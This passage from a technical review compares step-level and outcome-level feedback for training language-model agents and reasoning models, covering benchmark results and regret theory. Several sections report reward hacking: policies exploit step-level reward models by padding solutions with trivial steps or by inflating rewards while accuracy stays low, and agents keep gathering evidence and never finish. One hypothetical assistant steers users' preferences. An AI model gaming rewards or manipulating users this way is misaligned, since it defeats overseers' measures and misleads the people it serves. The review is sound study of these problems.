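Training begins with short pairs that have a clear difference. The second phase adds short pairs with a medium difference and medium-length pairs with a clear difference. The third adds the rest. The whole-trajectory pairs and IPR's pairs don't follow this schedule.

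Gao and colleagues present the schedule as a way to learn simple skills before complex ones, but it also filters out noise. If two groups are equally good, with a 50% chance of success each, five completions of each will favour the demonstration by 0.8 or more only 1% of the time, and by exactly 0.2 in 21% of cases. The first phase should therefore contain few false differences. The short, clear pairs also stay in use through all three phases, so part of the benefit could come from repeating reliable pairs rather than from the order.

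### Results on the three benchmarks

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over three training runs. The HPL rows use GPT-4o's division into groups. The last column averages six measures: both ALFWorld success rates, plus the average score and the success rate on each of the other two benchmarks.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop score | InterCode-SQL score | Average |
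|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, imitation | 61.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 52.0 |
| 1.5B, ETO | 65.5 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 55.4 |
| 1.5B, IPR | 65.2 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, HPL | 72.9 | 74.1 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 7B, imitation | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| 7B, ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| 7B, IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| 7B, HPL | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

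With the larger model, about three quarters of HPL's average lead over IPR comes from ALFWorld. On WebShop, HPL's success rate was 35.2% and IPR's was 33.7%, a difference of three tasks out of 200. This pattern makes sense if groups help most on long tasks, since the other two benchmarks allow only ten turns.

In one example, the IPR agent found the mug, put it in the cabinet and treated the task as complete. The HPL agent took it to the fridge first. On familiar ALFWorld tasks with the larger model, HPL also did better when an object had to be cleaned, succeeding in 21 of 27 tasks compared with IPR's 16. But each succeeded in 14 of the 16 tasks that involved heating.

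ETO and IPR performed almost equally in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Xiong and colleagues, who trained for several rounds and reported the best one, had found a three-point lead for IPR. After their first round, IPR scored 63.6 on WebShop and 68.7 on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, below ETO's best results. Gao and colleagues describe a single exploration phase, which may explain why IPR gained so little.

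How the demonstrations were divided also mattered. The best and worst versions of HPL differed by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one, more than the worst version's lead over IPR (1.2 and 1.4 points).

| Division into groups | 1.5B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Fixed size | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| Uncertainty | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

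Every version beat IPR on average. The version that used GPT-4o's division scored highest for both models, but by only 1.0 and 0.4 points. The other three ranked in a different order for each model, so these results don't show that cutting by uncertainty is better than cutting into three equal parts.

### Groups or training order?

HPL's gain over IPR combines the effects of the new pairs and the new training order. Gao and colleagues also trained HPL on all the group pairs at once, which roughly separates the two effects.

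| Training | 1.5B average | 7B average |
|---|---|---|
| IPR | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Group pairs added, all at once | 57.6 | 65.3 |
| Group pairs added, in three phases | 58.7 | 67.8 |

Adding groups accounts for about 2.1 points of the smaller model's gain, and the schedule for 1.2. For the larger model, they account for 1.5 and 2.5. The lower two rows appear to come from single runs, which would explain why the last one differs from the main results, so the exact split is uncertain. But the schedule clearly contributes a substantial part of the gain. Sorting by difference alone gave 58.3 for the smaller model and 66.9 for the larger, and sorting by length alone gave 57.5 and 66.7. For the smaller model, sorting by length alone was no better than using everything at once.

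Gao and colleagues removed each preference loss in turn from the larger model's training. Performance dropped on all three benchmarks each time, and it dropped most without the group loss. They conclude that groups are the main reason HPL works. However, only group pairs follow the schedule, so removing them also removes the schedule. The remaining loss is essentially IPR's. The ablation therefore can't show that the size of the comparison matters more than the training order, and it doesn't include a version trained on groups alone.

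HPL also used more data. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, collecting IPR's continuations took about 750,000 model calls, collecting the group pairs took another 194,000 to 221,000, and collecting ETO's whole attempts took 30,000. HPL needs all three kinds of data, which takes about a quarter more calls than IPR, and the experiments didn't give IPR the same number of extra calls. Dropping IPR's pairs would save more than two thirds of HPL's calls. The ablation suggests that this would reduce performance less than dropping the groups would, so it may be the better choice when simulation takes a lot of compute.

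### Evidence from other agent training

Other papers from 2026 also argue that comparing whole attempts is too coarse. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) repeats the objection that trajectory-level DPO gives all intermediate actions the same supervision. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) examines the statistical effect of this. Routine turns, in which little depends on the agent's choice, add variance to the update but no expected signal. Much of an ALFWorld search for a mug could be routine in this sense.

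*RTPO* (2026) adds that the result of an attempt depends on the state the agent inherited and on later luck, as well as on the turn being compared. A comparison isolates the turn's effect only if both attempts reach that turn in the same state. This supports branching from a shared history, as IPR and HPL do, but it doesn't favour groups over single turns.

*HiPER*, which trains agents by online reinforcement learning, provides some support for a middle level. It separates planning from execution because a policy that chooses only one action at a time has to learn long-range dependencies from a distant final reward. But other online methods instead improve how credit is assigned to single turns. *CAPO* (2026) uses one complete agent action as the unit for both assigning credit and updating the policy. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) estimates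 the advantage of each step by comparing it with steps from other attempts. Its "groups" are sets of comparable steps rather than runs of actions, and steps with more similar histories share more groups. Grouping steps this way reduces the bias from comparing different situations without requiring extra completions. The method significantly outperformed earlier online methods on ALFWorld and WebShop with the same two Qwen models that HPL used.

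These results suggest that single turns can be useful units when their values are accurate enough. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes one way to get such values without training a separate model to predict them. ITPO, a method for tutoring and recommendation, infers the credit for each turn and performs about as well as methods that train such a model. If this also works in simulated homes and shops, noise becomes a weaker reason to compare groups of turns instead of single turns.

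## Mathematical reasoning: human labels on every step or on the answer

The language-model agents in HPL and IPR needed several completions of a task to estimate whether an action was good. In a written mathematics solution, a person can often judge a step by reading it and the lines before it. The person gives the step an absolute label, correct or incorrect, whereas a comparison only ranks one behaviour above another.

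A *step-level reward model* (usually called a process reward model) learns from labels on individual steps and estimates the probability that each step is correct. An *answer-level reward model* (or outcome reward model) learns from solutions marked only as right or wrong.

### What the first mistake adds

Suppose a baker buys five boxes of 12 eggs, breaks six eggs, uses three in each cake and sells the cakes for $10 each. The baker earns $180, but a model adds the broken eggs instead of subtracting them and gets $220.

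| Step | Solution | Target from the wrong answer | Target from the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 eggs | Wrong | Correct |
| 2 | 60 + 6 = 66 eggs left | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | 66 ÷ 3 = 22 cakes | Wrong | None |
| 4 | 22 × $10 = $220 | Wrong | None |

The wrong answer shows that the solution contains a mistake, but the first mistake could be in any of the four steps. A label marking step 2 as the first mistake also shows that step 1 was right. An answer-level model has to learn to locate the mistake from other solutions, because its training target is the same for every step.

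The labels stop at the first mistake because steps 3 and 4 follow correctly from a false number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such steps ill-defined, so it labels everything up to a given step instead of the step alone. If a solution has no mistakes, both kinds of label give the same information.

To compare solutions, a program combines each solution's step scores into one number, often by multiplying them. If the baker's four steps score 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the product is 0.08, while a correct four-step solution with 0.95 for every step gets 0.81. Averaging would make the gap much smaller, with scores of 0.73 and 0.95. But multiplying favors shorter solutions, since a correct solution with ten steps at 0.95 gets only 0.60.

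The combined score has two uses. In *best-of-N selection*, a model writes N solutions and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, so the policy learns to write whatever the reward model rates highly, including solutions it rates highly by mistake.

### Two early studies

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of step and answer labels. It used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. People read the model's solutions next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The final data covered 1,560 solutions. A program could label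 the answers without human help by checking the final number.

Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and had people check solutions with correct answers for faulty reasoning. For each problem, the system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training of the policy | Choice of solution | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning among correct answers (%) |
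|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement on answers | Answer-level model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-level model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-level model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

In one solution with faulty reasoning, the model calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly doubled 6 to get 12, but explained the doubling by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

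Uesato and colleagues conclude that labels on answers are enough to get correct answers, but that sound reasoning requires feedback on steps or a reward model that imitates such feedback. But the large differences in reasoning come from imitating human solutions, which they also count as feedback on the process. Only the last two rows compare labels on steps with labels on answers, and their differences are too small to matter. The 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 8.3%, depending on whether one or both raters had to find a mistake. The step-level model also began as a copy of the answer-level model, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

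The answer-level model was surprisingly good at credit assignment. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps can more easily lead to a good result.

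OpenAI then repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People labelled each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but had no worked solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

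Most of these solutions had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

To test the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The step-level model's top-ranked solution had the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. The answer-level model did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it had trained on about ten times as much data as the step-level model. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level model got 72.9% right, the answer-level model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

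The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They used the large step-level model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- the judge's verdict on each step up to the first mistake
- the judge's verdict on whether the whole solution was free of mistakes
- an automatic check of the final answer.

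The step verdicts gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The judge's whole-solution verdicts came second because they rejected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The difference between the first two kinds of label is direct evidence that locating an error helps a learner. The same judge labeled the same solutions, and the second kind of label left out only the location of the mistake. These labels were computed, though the judge had learned from human ones. Lightman and colleagues add that marking the location takes people little extra effort, because without a known answer they have to find a mistake before they can call a solution wrong. The experiment measured how well reward models select solutions, and did not train a policy with them. It also doesn't settle how much data step labels can save in general, and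 theorists have since found limits on those savings.

The two studies may be compatible. Lightman and colleagues found that a few step labels work about as well as many answer labels, which matches Uesato's result, and that larger numbers of step labels work better than answer labels.

### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Step labels may have advantages besides accuracy. Lightman and colleagues argue that they directly reward a model for reasoning that people approve of, whereas a correct answer is only a proxy for good behaviour. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action when it happened, the assistant would not be rewarded for changing what they want later.

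*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that solutions with correct final answers can contain faulty reasoning. Experts looked for the first mistake in each of 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. Among those with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a mistake in the reasoning for primary-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two sets of harder problems, and 51.8% for the hardest set. On that set, a reward for correct answers would reinforce faulty solutions about as often as sound ones. Some of the mistakes were missing justifications rather than false statements.

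The evidence that step labels solve this problem is weaker. When Uesato and colleagues used their reward models for reinforcement learning, 3.8% of correct answers had faulty reasoning with the step-level model and 3.4% with the answer-level one. They expect a larger difference in other fields, where bad behaviour such as manipulation can improve the measured result. They also caution that the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. If they don't, a person can approve every step without having checked how the model reached its answer.

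### Why DeepSeek returned to answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how far a model can get with rewards for the final answer. To train R1-Zero, the researchers had the model write 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

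If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 are formatted correctly, each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the correct opening of a wrong solution is penalized too. Even so, R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training used about 5.3 million solutions, so the penalties on correct steps had many chances to average out.

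DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy inevitably learns to exploit the reward model. Retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

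The third reason also applies to answer-level reward models. DeepSeek avoided those too for reasoning tasks, because a policy can exploit them. It replaced learned rewards with rules, which are easier to write for a final answer than for a step. DeepSeek reports that step-level models are good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation. It gives no figures for this comparison and notes that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

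Stopping at the first mistake is also less useful with models like R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero learned to reconsider its work and try another approach. But *The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines a solution that contains an error as erroneous, however it continues. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. This label describes the step accurately, but a reward based on it could discourage a model from trying an idea and then abandoning it.

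### Finding the error

ProcessBench tests DeepSeek's second objection by requiring a model to find the first mistake in a solution or conclude that there is none. The task was hard even for the annotators, who had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and were given a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few experts agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest set, the first three experts agreed on where the first mistake was only 48% of the time.

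Alibaba's Qwen team then compared models of the same kind trained on step labels from people, from a language model and from completions (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*). For the completion labels, a program finished each solution eight times from a given step and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

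| Source of the step labels | Training examples | F1 for finding the first mistake | Correct answers in best-of-8 selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels were clearly best for finding mistakes, despite the smaller dataset, but came last in selecting answers. The differences in selection were small, and a majority vote beat all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that selection counts only the final answer. A reward model loses points if it rejects a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is faulty.

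The completions also do not measure correctness directly, because, as in IPR and HPL, they estimate whether the policy can still succeed, and a capable policy may recover from a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the language model placed the mistake in the same location. A model of the same size then scored 73.5 on finding mistakes and 67.6% on selection. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only instructed to check each step, scored 87.9 on finding mistakes.

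Human labels were still valuable in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on ordinary step-level training, but found that step annotations were still particularly important for locating errors. A model trained on automatically inferred labels did very poorly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial chains of symbolic reasoning with seven to ten steps each. Models had to find the first unsupported step in a chain, so one false alarm before it gave the wrong location. The strongest model tested, Gemini-3.1, judged 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first unsupported step in only 82.5% of the chains.

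### Exploiting the step scores

A reward model that is good at finding mistakes can still be a poor reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning with step-level rewards alone raised rewards to nearly perfect while accuracy stayed below 4%.

Some failures come from how the program combines the scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) gave the average step score a weight of 40% in the reward, and solutions kept getting longer during training. Adding trivial steps can raise the average without fixing any errors. If a four-step solution has one wrong step, 75% of its steps are correct, and six more trivial steps raise this to 90%.

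*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up the step rewards made training collapse almost immediately. Its method, PURE, bases the reward on the lowest-scoring step, so extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. This delayed the model's exploitation of the step rewards but didn't prevent it. The paper reports an average accuracy of 49.3% with step rewards alone (measured before the exploitation began), 48.3% with answer checks alone, and 53.3% with step rewards plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

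More accurate labels don't necessarily make a reward harder to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two step-level models on the solutions in PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, and the other only from a language model's own estimates of where the first mistake was. They then used each model as a reward, combining its step scores with PURE's method.

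With a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model as the policy, training on the human-labelled reward collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. Training on the unsupervised reward ran to the end and reached an average accuracy of 54.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on answer checks. With a smaller mathematics model, the averages were 47.3% for the unsupervised reward and 43.2% for answer checks. A general-purpose model, however, learned to exploit both the human-labelled and the unsupervised reward. The unsupervised reward was not especially good at finding mistakes, with an average F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why it was more robust than the human-labelled reward.

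These results weaken DeepSeek's claim that exploitation is inevitable but support its preference for keeping an answer check. Another option is to use step rewards only at the start. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with a reward for each turn and another for the result. With fixed weights, the turn rewards kept rising after the 30th update while the results got worse, because the agents went on gathering evidence and often didn't finish the task. Reducing the weight of the turn rewards to zero between the 20th and 30th updates mitigated the problem.

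A program can also use the location of the mistake without rewarding every step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) aims to penalise the error but not the correct steps before it. It also describes an earlier method that rewards a wrong solution according to the share of steps before the first mistake. In the baker's problem, that share is one in four. This method gives credit for partial progress, but still gives the whole solution one reward.

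### From solutions to trajectories

The controlled comparison by Lightman and colleagues supports the case for stage-level feedback, since knowing where an attempt failed helped when the judge and the attempts were kept the same. But "correct" means the same thing at every step of a solution, so a learner can compare scores from different steps. Comparisons within one stage of a robot's task, like those STAIR favours, don't put different stages on a common scale.

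Absolute labels don't distinguish between two correct steps, even if one makes much more progress, whereas a comparison could. Pairing a correct continuation with an incorrect one from the same partial solution turns step labels into comparisons, much as HPL pairs two groups of actions with a shared history. Two correct continuations would still produce no preference because they have the same label.

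The rules for combining scores don't transfer easily from mathematics to robotics either. One false step can invalidate a whole derivation, so it makes sense to multiply the step scores or take the lowest. For a robot, adding the stage scores is often more suitable, because a slightly clumsy reach may do no harm if the grasp succeeds. Stopping the labelling at a robot's first mistake would also be wasteful, since the actions after a poor grasp can still be good or bad.

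Selection is even harder to transfer to robots. A program can write 1,860 solutions and discard all but one, but a robot can't undo the effects of its failed attempts. Outside a simulator, a stage-level reward model would therefore be useful mainly for training, where a policy has the most opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

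## Regret bounds: what theory says about dividing an episode

When researchers make feedback finer in an experiment, they usually change other things too, such as the amount of data or the order of training. In a mathematical model, they can change the number of pieces an attempt is divided into and hold everything else fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) analysed how this number affects the speed of learning when an agent receives one label for each piece.

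### One label per segment

In this model, each attempt, or *episode*, lasts $H$ steps, and the program divides it into $m$ segments of equal length. Each step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The agent receives a label at the end of each segment. A *binary label* is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up is $\sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the total reward in the segment. A *sum label* is $R$ plus random noise from every step. With $m=1$ there is one label for the whole episode, and with $m=H$ there is one for every step.

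Du and colleagues measure the speed of learning by the learning regret over $K$ episodes,

$$\mathcal{R}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the reward that the best policy earns in an average episode and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the same quantity for the policy the agent uses in episode $k$. An agent that earns 18 per episode when it could have earned 20, and does so for 100 episodes before it learns to act perfectly, has a regret of 200. With a good learning algorithm, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$. Four times as many episodes then only double the total loss, and the average loss per episode halves.

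For binary labels, the algorithm estimates the rewards that best explain the labels so far, adds random noise to the estimates, and follows the best policy for these noisy rewards. The noise is larger where the data leave more doubt, so the agent tries actions that may be better than they look. Its regret is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)\times\sqrt K\times(\text{polynomial and logarithmic factors}).$$

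No algorithm can avoid the exponential. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, some tasks force any algorithm to a regret of at least the order of

$$\exp\!\Big(\big(\tfrac12-c\big)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\Big)\sqrt{|S||A|\,mK},$$

where $c$ can be as small as one likes if $K$ is large enough.

If $Hr_{\max}=20$, the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ is about 22,000 for an undivided episode, 12 for four segments and 1.6 for 20 segments. The large factor for undivided episodes means that an agent with one label per episode may keep losing reward for a very long time. It doesn't mean that the agent loses 22,000 times as much reward, since it can't lose more than 40 in any episode. With nine states and five actions, the lower bound for undivided episodes applies only after at least 870 million episodes.

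### When every attempt gets a thumbs up

The exponential comes from the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep around zero and almost flat for large totals. Du and colleagues prove the lower bound using a task in which the agent makes one important choice at the start. The right choice earns $r_{\max}$ on every later step, and the wrong one earns slightly less.

In an example with 100 steps and $r_{\max}=0.2$, the wrong choice earns 10% less than the right one, so the two totals are 20 and 18. The last two columns of the table give estimates of how much data the agent needs to tell from the labels which choice it made, assuming it knows both rates in advance and requires a difference of two standard errors.

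| Segments | Factor in the bound | Thumbs down after the right choice | Thumbs down after the wrong choice | Episodes needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 66 million | 180 million | 180 million |
| 4 | 12 | 0.67% | 1.10% | 470 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 11.9% | 14.2% | 90 | 900 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 26.9% | 28.9% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 45.0% | 45.5% | 400 | 40,000 |

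With one label per episode, nearly every attempt gets a thumbs up and the labels are useless. Dividing the episode into four segments fixes most of the problem. But labelling each of the 100 steps is worse than labelling 10 segments, because a single step contains so little of the difference between attempts that its label is nearly random. The lower bound reflects this through the factor $\sqrt m$, which grows with the number of segments. Dividing an episode therefore helps only while the segments are long enough that nearly all of them would get the same label.

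The theorems measure regret over episodes and don't account for the effort of labelling. If a person has to give each label, the last column matters more, and by that measure 20 segments are no better than four. The calculation also assumes that the wrong choice loses a little reward on every step. If two attempts differ at a single step, shorter segments keep helping, because they contain less unrelated reward to push the label towards the flat part of the curve.

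Du and colleagues ran simulations with 100-step episodes and $r_{\max}=0.5$. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, and it grew explosively as the number fell from 20 to 1. Over that range, the theoretical factor rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion. (The paper prints a larger range because it leaves out $r_{\max}$.)

### When the label is a sum

With sum labels, by contrast, the regret of the paper's best algorithm grows as $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$, and the lower bound is $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$. Apart from a logarithm, neither depends on $m$.

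The same example shows why. Suppose each of the 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The totals of the two attempts differ by 2, and the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 10. In each quarter of the episode, the difference is 0.5 and the noise is 5. Adding the four quarters gives a difference of 2 and noise of 10 again, so the agent has learned nothing new about which attempt was better. In the simulations with sum labels, regret stayed almost constant for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones.

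In this theory, dividing an episode into segments helps mainly by preventing saturation. Knowing where the reward was lost adds little, since an agent that keeps trying new behaviour can work that out by comparing totals. But the bound describes long training, because it includes a start-up term that grows as $H^5$ and becomes negligible only after a huge number of episodes. It therefore has little bearing on a robot that learns from a few hundred labels.

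### Where to cut

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended these results to tasks with too many states to list. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of each state and action. The bounds follow the same pattern as before, with the number of features replacing the number of states. With binary labels, the lower bound is $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\,d\sqrt{Km}$. With sums, the upper and lower bounds are both about $d\sqrt{HK}$, regardless of the number of segments. If the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, the regret bound increases by a polynomial amount.

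Their other question was whether a program could do better by choosing the boundaries itself. It sees the whole trajectory, picks the cuts using the features of the states and actions, and only then receives a thumbs up or down for each segment. In the resulting bound, a segment of $\ell$ steps contributes

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}}+2+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}.$$

Each segment contributes one divided by the slope of the sigmoid at the largest total reward the segment could have. This contribution grows so fast with length that lengthening one segment increases the sum by more than shortening the others reduces it. If the 100-step episode has four segments of 25 steps, the contributions add up to about 600. With three segments of 10 steps and one of 70, they add up to 1.2 million. The bound depends on the square root of this sum, so the uneven division makes that factor about 45 times larger. For a fixed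 number of segments, equal lengths give the smallest bound.

The features affect the bound only through logarithms, so choosing the cuts by what happens in the trajectory does not substantially improve it. Liu and colleagues have no lower bound for unequal segments, so they leave open whether this is a property of the problem or of their proof. In their simulations, equal segments did best, and regret generally rose as the division became more uneven. But the simulated task had no natural stages, because the agent moved to a random next state whatever it did, and the reward depended only on its current action.

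The formula also assumes that every step could earn the maximum reward. In a real task, carrying an object may take many steps and earn little reward, while placing it may take few steps and earn a lot. Saturation depends on the reward a segment contains, so the argument seems to favour segments with similar amounts of reward, even if their lengths differ.

This does not show that STARE and HPL are wrong to try to cut where one sub-task ends and the next begins, because the model leaves out the main reason for doing so, which is that people may find a complete sub-task easier to judge. In the model, the reliability of a label depends only on the total reward in the segment, so a clip that starts halfway through a grasp and ends halfway through the carrying is as easy to judge as a complete grasp with the same total reward. Du and colleagues themselves motivate segments with the example of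 people rating how a car passes an intersection or parks, and such manoeuvres rarely take equally long. The theory is a reason to split a very long stage in two, but not to cut through the middle of a short one.

### When totals are enough

The result for sums fits a more general theorem about learning from recordings. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares recordings that include the reward of every step (*process supervision*) with recordings that include only the total (*outcome supervision*). The paper's method for totals looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm.

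The obvious danger is the one in the example of the tipped cup, where the totals were right but the blame fell on the wrong step. Whether this matters depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the recordings represent what the new policy will do. For a new policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ that produced the recordings, state-action coverage is

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{\text{chance that }\pi\text{ reaches }s\text{ and takes }a}{\text{chance that }\pi_{\text{off}}\text{ does}}.$$

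Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for complete trajectories, and it can be far larger. Suppose the recorded policy chose each of two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, the actions didn't affect later states, and the new policy always chooses the first action. The ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole trajectory.

Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller ratio is the one that counts. With $n$ recordings and a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, the error in the predicted value of the new policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

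$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Algorithms that receive a reward for every step also need data in proportion to $C$, so learning from total rewards is no harder than learning from per-step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose that the recordings contain two ways of grasping a cup, both of which leave the arm in the same state, and two ways of placing it. What happens after the grasp depends only on that state, so all four combinations occur. Let $e$ be the error in the learned reward of each movement. If the learned totals are right for all four combinations, then

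$$e(\text{grasp}_1)+e(\text{place}_1)=e(\text{grasp}_2)+e(\text{place}_1)=0,$$

and the same holds with the other placing. Subtracting shows that both grasps have the same error, and so do both placings. The learned reward may give every grasp 2 too much and every placing 2 too little, but this is only potential shaping and can't make the worse grasp look better.

The full proof replaces "right" with "nearly right". At a state that the recordings visit often, the accumulated error can't vary much between different ways of reaching it or continuing from it, because the total error would then vary too. Large errors can remain only at states the recordings rarely visit, and the new policy visits those at most $C$ times as often as the recordings do. The resulting errors from each step add up over the episode instead of multiplying.

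So the ambiguity of the tipped cup disappears with enough varied data, but that may take many recordings. A factor of $H^{3/2}$ in the error means a factor of $H^3$ in the number of recordings, which is about 262,000 for the 64-step segments in the PAWS experiments. The theorem is therefore compatible with a large practical advantage for step labels, and with the finding of Taranovic and colleagues that the values of single steps were unreliable after 500 comparisons.

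The theorem is also less helpful for language models than the paper's title suggests. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state and the four combinations never occur. State-action coverage is then essentially the same as trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The improvement applies to robots and other systems that can reach the same state by several routes.

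When a program computes step labels by completing the task several times, as in IPR, the success rate after a step estimates how good the situation is, not how much the step improved it. If the reward equals this success rate, an agent that waits in a state with an 80% chance of success can receive 0.8 at every step. Jia and colleagues show that such rewards can make a poor policy look best, whereas rewarding each action's advantage never does. Advantages measured under a base policy add up over an attempt, on average, to the improvement over that policy, so waiting adds nothing.

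### Exploring with one total per attempt

An agent that collects its own data has to create the varied combinations that the proof relies on. The algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this by following its current policy for the first $h$ steps of an episode and a fixed reference policy for the rest, repeating this for every value of $h$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, it needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible data set would provide and $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate functions.

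The algorithm estimates the rewards and the value of each state together. The more common approach, training a reward model first and then exploring with it, can fail completely. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an inaccurate reward model keeps the agent in a region where its attempts never reveal the error, so no amount of data is enough.

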